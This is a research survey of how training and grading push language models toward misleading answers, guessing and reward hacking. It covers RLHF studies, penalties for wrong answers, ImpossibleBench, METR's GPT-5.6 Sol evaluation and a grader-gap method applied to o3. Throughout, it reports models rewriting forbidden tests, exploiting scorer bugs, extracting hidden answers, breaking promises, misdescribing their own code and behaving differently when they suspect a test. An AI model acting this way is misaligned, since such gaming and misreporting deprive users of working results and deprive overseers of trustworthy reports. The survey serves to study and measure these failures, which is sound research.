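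Raters can also approve a false answer unrelated to their own opinions because the model's argument for it is persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary training produces this effect. The study is unusual because people judged the answers both before and after training, and it led to a dispute about what counts as ordinary training.

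They used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. A pilot study had shown that people check such programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

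For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run the code. They were paid more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
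|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. When a model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, people judged its answers less accurately than chance. Between 71% and 90% of people, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the training than before. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

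Wen and colleagues also found that the reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training it invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing, and it stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. In one case, a program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

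As a check, the researchers trained models on the true answers instead. Accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong answers from these models much less often than from models trained on the flawed signals. This suggests that the flawed signals caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

Other researchers who wanted to build on this study ran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. At first they got the same result, with reward rising and accuracy falling a little. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, so they inspected the code.

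They found that the program cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model, less than a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o classified the shortened passages as insufficient to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. The reward model received no passage at all. In most cases, then, the model lacked the information to answer and the reward model had no way to check the answer, so training could reward little except a convincing argument.

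The critics repeated the experiment but gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. This time accuracy rose with the reward, to about 70%. They give the starting accuracy as 49% in one place and 36% in another, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is large either way.

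To see which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement must have come from the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts had removed part of the original effect. The prompts may have mattered a good deal, because they described a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the passage, and invented quotations had been one of the trained model's most effective tricks.

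The original researchers replied that the limited reward model was part of the design. People often have too little time to check an answer against a long document, and the reward model was meant to have the same weakness. They added that training libraries commonly shorten texts and that many companies can't afford to train on very long ones. They stood by their description of the deception as unintended because they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

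The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened passages. Graders who can't check a claim are a normal part of human feedback. The critics say the paper never mentions that the reward model didn't see the passage, but an appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. It is harder to see why a developer would want to train a model on questions it usually can't answer. The experiment is best read as evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its grader has the facts. This happens in practice, for example when somebody asks about events after the model's training ended. The honest answer in that situation is "I don't know", but the task required the model to pick an option.

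For the same reason, the reading results don't show that training taught a model to hide something it knew. If the model couldn't tell which option was right, it was bluffing. To show that it was dishonest in the stricter sense, researchers would have to test what it believed.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not ask people to judge the answers, so their experiment couldn't detect whether a model that is right 70% of the time argues very persuasively in the other 30%. They did not rerun the programming task. The code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training on a weak check can make errors harder for people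 to find, although it rests on the judgements of ten students.

Neither side tested the combination that matters most for truthfulness, in which the model reads the whole passage and the reward model doesn't. The model and the reward model both usually lacked the facts in the original experiment, and both had them in the corrected one. Cotra worries about a model that knows more than its grader, and the authors' reply describes this as the realistic case. Training such a model could reward true answers because they are easier to argue for, or it could reward whichever answer the model can make most convincing.

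## Evidence from automatically graded tasks: guessing and reward gaming

When a program grades answers against a key, a model can't raise its score by agreeing with the grader or sounding persuasive. But even if the program never marks a false answer as correct, this grading can still train a model to state guesses as facts. Code can also pass a test without doing what the user asked.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

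Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns 1 mark and everything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.3 marks on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 30 marks but makes about 70 false statements, which it would have avoided by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a short proof that "I don't know" is never the best answer under this kind of marking, however unsure the model is.

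"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date is right about once in 365 times, so if wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer.

The grader makes no mistakes here. It gives a false answer the same score as "I don't know", whereas a rater who shares a misconception scores a false answer above a true one. Training still rewards guessing because some guesses are right. Suppose training samples eight answers to a question, and the model guesses half the time, otherwise says "I don't know", and gets 30% of its guesses right. About 73% of such groups then contain a correct guess, and in those groups "I don't know" scores below the average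 and becomes less likely. Wrong guesses become less likely too, but the next question has a different answer, and the habit of guessing can still carry over to it.

The most direct evidence that a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing is Wei and colleagues' TruthRL experiment, in which training with such a reward eliminated "I don't know" and increased false answers. Their reward gave −1 instead of 0 to both errors and admissions of ignorance, but the incentive to guess is the same because the two still score equally.

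A model can guess this way without having any false beliefs. If it represents 30 September as one possible birthday among many but states it as fact, it is bluffing, which is dishonest in the sense used earlier.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten well-known benchmarks treat uncertainty. Nine of them mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct.

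This evidence shows how companies compare models, and only indirectly what they reward in training. It still matters because developers choose which version to release partly by such scores. Suppose two versions of a model know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70, but makes 30 false statements. A company that picks the higher-scoring version picks the one that guesses, even if it never used the benchmark in training.

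Kalai and colleagues also reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison fits the argument about guessing, but it covers a whole stage of training, so it can't show that right-or-wrong marking was the cause.

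### Where the guesses come from

Marking can only reinforce guesses that the model already makes. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies them even if every statement in the training text is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, by classifying a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ the share of errors in the text that the model itself produces. Then

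$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the middle term is tiny. Pretraining also tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model could lower its prediction penalty by correcting a miscalibration of this kind. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements should therefore produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

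Birthdays have no pattern that would let a model work out one it has not seen. For such facts, a base model's minimum error rate depends on the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new.

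None of this makes false statements inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound applies to models that predict text well, which such a database would not do.

The theory has a narrow notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, notes that the earlier version defines a fact as anything that can occur in the source documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its theorems assume that the training text contains no errors. They therefore explain why models invent birthdays better than they explain why models repeat false claims from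 their training text, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

### Making errors cost something

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school exams. A test sets a confidence threshold $t$, takes away $t/(1-t)$ marks for each wrong answer and gives 0 for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

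from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 marks (the paper prints 2 at one point, but its own formula gives 3), and the guess that was worth 0.3 is now worth −1.8.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
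| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6 | −3 | −1 |

Several national exams in India deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Partial credit for leaving a question blank has the same effect as a penalty. If a correct answer earns one mark, "I don't know" earns half a mark and a wrong answer earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

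Earlier researchers had proposed penalties for false answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, and they want this done in the benchmarks companies already care about rather than in another specialised test. A model that doesn't know the threshold can't do best on both strict and lenient tests unless it is always right, because caution raises its score on a strict test and lowers it on a lenient one. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can do best on every test by answering when its confidence meets the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Testers can check whether a model does this by changing the threshold and seeing whether its errors change as they should. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can do it.

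TruthRL gives some reason for optimism, because its three-way reward is this scheme with a threshold of 50%. After training with that reward, the model declined some questions, and about 60% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 37% under the right-or-wrong reward, which made it answer every question.

Web search can supply facts a model lacks, but when the search doesn't find the answer, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

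A penalty for wrong answers also makes mistakes in the answer key more harmful. Under right-or-wrong marking, the key that lists Darwin as the capital of Australia gives "Darwin" 1 mark and "Canberra" 0. With a threshold of 75%, "Canberra" gets −3, so the gap between the false answer and the true one grows from 1 mark to 4. Stronger penalties therefore make sense only when the key is reliable.

### Coding tests that no correct program can pass

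Reward gaming, unlike guessing, requires a fault in the grader. To measure gaming without judging each case by hand, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the unit tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In one task, a function must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by $k$ and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with $k = 3$, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but the altered test requires an answer of three.

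Models were told to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. A model can pass the altered tests only by departing from the specification or changing the tests, so the pass rate is the rate of gaming, and an ideal model would score 0%.

Zhong and colleagues built 103 tasks from short, difficult programming problems and 349 from real repairs to large software projects. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected test result altered and another with an added test that contradicted an existing one. On the repair tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in the first version and 54% in the second. On the short problems, it passed only 2.9% in the first version. Some models rewrote the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the result needed to pass it.

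More capable models generally gamed the tests more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's newer models at the time, did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models also gamed the altered tests more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, possibly because gaming an impossible test in a large program still requires understanding the program.

On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, which included instructions to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape the code around the tests. OpenAI's o3 still gamed 33% with the same strict prompt. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to how well models did on the original, solvable problems. On the repair tasks, loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's gaming rate only from 54% to 66%.

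Letting models stop and ask for help also reduced gaming. Normally they received feedback on each failed submission and had to keep going. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's gaming rate on the repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' gaming therefore depended on having no accepted way to report that the task was impossible.

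### When honest work could have succeeded

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered a shortcut but could also be solved honestly. This avoids the unusual pressure of an impossible task, where honest work is certain to fail. The tasks took several steps with real software tools, and a model could skip a required check, infer the answer from nearby data or interfere with the code that measured success. According to the paper, models with more intensive training in reasoning took the shortcuts more reliably, and not because they were confused about the task.

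METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that several companies' models had exploited errors in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them. A model can therefore describe the intended task correctly and still do something else. Many graders would reward a model for saying that cheating is wrong, so the disavowal is weak evidence of what the model will do.

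Asking for honest work doesn't always help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a test in which a model gamed the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The strict ImpossibleBench prompt reduced gaming, perhaps because, unlike a general appeal to the designer's intentions, it named the specific problem and told the model what to do about it.

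Developers can also try to repair the graders. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the flaws behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start. Some repairs have drawbacks. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful gaming, but models also did worse on the original tasks because tests help with legitimate programming too. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved performance on the original tasks, but it only stopped models from gaming the grader by editing the tests.

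Another option is to have a second model look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on short problems but only 42–65% on the large repairs. In one case the monitors missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified the behaviour that the faulty test required on the grounds of compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

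If such a monitor became part of the training signal, its misses would matter more than its average accuracy. Suppose it catches 60 of every 100 gamed solutions and training penalises those. The other 40 keep their full reward, so by the covariance formula they become more common relative to the 60 it caught. Gaming would fall overall, but a larger share of what remained would come with a plausible excuse.

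### A measurement that depends on the marking

Gaming makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model exploits a loophole.

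In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it had detected cheating more often than in any other public model tested with the same basic set-up. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

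| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

An invented example shows why the choice of how to count cheating matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, five cheat and two fail. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the five cheating attempts are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks fall beyond the horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it under the other two rules.

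Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed if it had worked honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it would have succeeded. The recorded runs can't show which assumption is right for a given task. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It instead used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

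In another of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. Hiding tests therefore protects less reliably against a capable agent than the ImpossibleBench result suggests.

### How rates differ between models and between tests

By late 2026, some models had very low rates of gaming in independent tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the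 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's own page, and the others come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The figures for two Google models are far apart, so which company made a model does not fully explain the differences. OpenAI's models seem to have improved within a few months. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

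An average cheating rate can hide how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others averages 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model has a specific weakness that a developer might repair, while the second could cheat in any scenario.

Other tests give quite different cheating rates for the same model. In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a benchmark called CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini had 75% and Grok 78%. In a third test, an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and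 Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%.

Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was thus about 4%, 11% or 30%, depending on the test. The tests differ in their temptations, instructions and definitions of cheating, and METR notes that the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. None of these percentages is therefore the model's general rate of cheating. The ranking of models is somewhat more stable. Claude Opus 5.5 had a much lower rate than Grok and at least some Gemini models on both Gray Swan's test and CheatBench. Even a low rate can mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one of peralice's environments, adding a line that said it was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%.

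### Shortcuts and false reports

Gray Swan counts cheating, whether or not the agent says anything false, although Fakti.bg's headline calls this behaviour lying. A model that games a test and tells the user exactly what it did has disobeyed an instruction but misled nobody. If it instead says that the program works as requested, it has also made a false claim of success.

| Case | What the measure counts | What the model said about it |
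|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passing an impossible test | Not scored; some programs described the trick openly in comments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Exploiting the environment or breaking the task's rules | Not part of the time-horizon figures; METR separately notes concealment |
| A Gray Swan scenario about disk space | Crossing a boundary | No report at all |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in peralice's test | Cheating as judged by a grader | False statements about its own code |

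In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 passed one contradictory test by writing code that registered as equal to any text it was compared with. GPT-5 wrote in a comment beside the code that this was to satisfy the tests, so a reviewer who read it would have learned the truth. The benchmark counts this program the same as one with a misleading justification, so GPT-5's 76% measures how often it gamed the tests, not how often it would give a false account of its work.

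In the Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent made no false claim, but anyone who took its silence to mean success would have been wrong. The agent in Lang and colleagues' example, which hid its error messages, relied on people making the same assumption.

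Peralice's case is the clearest example of a false report. A grader had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them led peralice to think at first that the grader was faulty. Peralice then found that the model had claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the difference materially changed what the solution did. Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, but it does show how a false report can hide a shortcut from someone who reads the explanation instead of the code.

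Whether training encourages false reports depends on how the reports are graded. A unit test checks only the code, so the reward is the same whether the model's report is true or false. Many developers also use a human rater or a second model to judge the explanation. If that grader scores a confident claim that the job is finished above an admission that the tests were faulty, a false report gets a higher reward than a true one. Adding a human or a language model to catch what the tests miss can therefore bring back the problem that the tests were meant to solve.

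### What else changes when a model learns to game

Training a model on one badly designed test might teach it to cheat more generally. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports an experiment in which the training examples showed gaming only on tasks where it did minor harm. After training, the rate of successful gaming on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In another version, none of the training tasks involved oversight, but gaming that required the model to act to avoid oversight still rose from 23% to 50%.

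Gaming spread more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so greater ability did not prevent it. But the tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, which makes it easier for a habit to carry over. The models also learned from examples of gaming instead of discovering it through reward, and training strengthened something the model already did quite often, at a starting rate of 28%.

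InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Gray Swan results, mentions a similar finding from an August 2026 Anthropic study, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Marks and colleagues describe training as selecting a character, which would explain this spread, since someone who secretly games a test against instructions is probably dishonest in other ways too. If gaming works like the insecure code they discuss, a training prompt that openly permits shortcuts should limit the spread, because taking a permitted shortcut is no sign of bad character. Permission would not stop the gaming itself, so the developer would still get code that passes without doing the job.

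A learned quirk can also pass to later models. MIRI's overview describes a case that OpenAI reported in April 2026, in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune later models, which picked up the same habit. A habit of reporting success on unfinished work could spread in the same way. Unlike the goblins, which were easy to notice, it would be much less likely to be seen by a developer who trusted the reports.

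## Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Cheating rates and accuracy scores don't show why a model cheats or answers accurately. A truthful model and one that pursues its score get the same marks wherever the grader rewards the truth. To find out which kind of model they have, developers need to vary something and see how the answers change.

### What a score leaves out

A score can even hide whether the answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides a model's answers into correct ones, hacks that the grader accepts, and answers that the grader rejects. If a correct answer has probability $p_G$ and a hack has probability $p_H$, the expected reward is

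$$p_G + p_H$$

so it doesn't matter how the total splits between the two. A model that solves 60% of its tasks and games another 10% scores 70%. If further training takes it to 50% solved and 30% gamed, its score rises to 80% while the share of correct answers falls.

A better grader can separate correct answers from hacks. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts an answer as a hack if it earns reward while a loophole exists but fails once the loophole is closed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a hint. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when they removed or replaced it.

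This test shows that the model wasn't solving the problems, but it doesn't show why. The model may have copied hints by rote, or it may have worked out that the hint would match the answer key. When a model's answers are all correct, closing loopholes doesn't distinguish a truthful model from a reward-seeker, because both keep passing.

### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about five changes that a researcher could make or wait for:

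| Change | Training favours what scores best | Truthful habits survive | The model pursues the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that its grader now prefers something else | No change until further training | No change | Answers shift at once towards the new preference |
| Nobody grades the answer | The trained behaviour continues | The model stays truthful | No clear prediction, unless the model still expects a grade |
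| Optimisation increases | False answers spread where they outscore true ones | Falsehoods that the model rarely gave stay rare | Answers depend more on beliefs about the grader, even if scores stay level |
| Developers correct the signal | False answers fade as training continues | There is little damage to repair | Answers improve as soon as the model knows, where the new grader can check them |
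| Researchers measure belief separately from the answer | No prediction | Answers match beliefs | Answers depart from beliefs where the grader is wrong |

The scoring account yields the fewest predictions and is compatible with either of the other two, so it is often more useful to test whether the model is following a habit, truthful or not, or pursuing a score.

More optimisation is a poor way to make that comparison. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes best-of-$N$ selection with an imperfect reward model. As $N$ grew, the true quality of the chosen answers rose and then fell in some cases. In others it fell from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed flat before suddenly improving at large sample sizes. The declines were worse when the reward model was trained on noisy labels or less data. Best-of-$N$ selection doesn't change the model's weights,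 so the model can't have acquired a new habit or goal. Selection alone caused the decline, which supports the scoring account but provides no evidence about motives.

Better signals help. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model learned to answer questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the format of the answer, the reward grew 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold. The gain in accuracy per unit of reward was 0.17, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for rewards that also depended on the answer itself. The scoring account predicts this, but so does the claim that models pursue the score, since a model pursuing reward would read charts carefully if that increased its reward. Separating the two would require correcting the signal partway through training and telling the model about the correction before its next update. A model pursuing reward would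 change its behavior immediately, whereas a habit would take time to fade.

The closest to a clean test is to change what a model believes about its grader and give no rewards afterwards. If the model is following a fixed habit, its behavior should not change.

### Giving a model a new belief about its grader

The easy way to run this test is to state in the prompt that the grader prefers one thing and users prefer another. Højmark and colleagues found that this could detect reward-seeking but couldn't measure how much there was. Some models recognised the stated conflict as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote the code that users were said to prefer because it took the contrast for a test. The results also depended on where the statement appeared. Versions of o3 responded most when it was in the user's message, while GPT-5.5 responded most when it was in the developer's instructions.

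Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model's weights. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, memos, textbook passages and meeting transcripts that treat a claim as true, and another model trains on them by predicting the next token. They used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each claim. The documents describe what a grader or some other party prefers, but they don't show an AI system acting on that preference, because the model might imitate the behavior.

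For most of the study, the preferences concerned harmless matters of style in the programming language Python. They covered whether to build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an ordinary loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason to favour one except habit or somebody's preference.

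A first attempt used documents about only one party, and failed because the model inferred from them what other parties wanted, which is called belief transfer. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that an invented European law required list comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote them. Its behaviour changed about as much whichever party the documents described, so the change didn't show whom it was trying to please.

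The solution was to set the grader against another party and train two copies of the model. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. In their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

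where $R$ is the rate at which a copy's answers show the feature $f$. Suppose the copy whose grader likes comprehensions uses them 70% of the time, and the copy whose grader likes loops uses them 30% of the time. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies used comprehensions 90% of the time out of habit, the gap would be zero. A copy that followed the other party would give a negative gap.

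To compare tests, they express the same difference in log-odds, because a rate near 0% can't fall much and a rate near 100% can't rise much. Increases from 1% to 5% and from 48% to 52% are both 4 percentage points, but in log-odds the first is about 1.65 and the second about 0.16.

The other parties were the developers who use language models, OpenAI's leadership, and the invented European law. The law served as a control because it has little relevance to a model writing code.

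### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these involved a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

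Averaged over the 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the earliest and latest versions, whether the opposing party was users, leadership or the law. The estimated probability of a rise was essentially 100% in all three cases. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed much less, so later versions had not simply become more obedient to every party the documents described.

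The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but on longer programming exercises the probability of a rise was only 60–81%, depending on the opposing party. In one set of tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably fell. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in those tasks, or the tasks may have prompted less thought about grading.

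A preference for quotation marks is very different from truthfulness, so they also tested honesty. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, a model can finish its work only with a particular editing tool. To get the access the tool requires, it must promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

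| Version of o3 | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The gap was also small for the early version and large for the late version in a second test, in which a model suffers some loss unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

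The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it trained on any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore didn't make it less honest, but it became far more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below where it started, perhaps because both reminded it of honesty.

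This is the strongest evidence so far for the claim that models come to pursue the score. A model with a firm habit of keeping promises would have kept them in both conditions, and one with a firm habit of finishing tasks would have broken them in both. The late version's honesty depended on what it believed its grader wanted, even when it had documents saying that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In one hand-picked case, it recalled that the leadership treats any deception as a failure. It reasoned that the unit tests would decide the result, then made the promise and broke it.

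### Does the method find the right party?

No one knows in advance whose preferences o3 follows, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On the short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each copy had been trained to please. When they set the grader against the users, for example, the copy trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points for list comprehensions.

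On the other three tests, however, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and this copy learned its new preference less thoroughly than the other copies did. Training still moved it towards users on all four tests. The result could also mean that the documents about graders are a little more persuasive than those about users. That would inflate every gap in the grader's favour, so changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its size in a single model.

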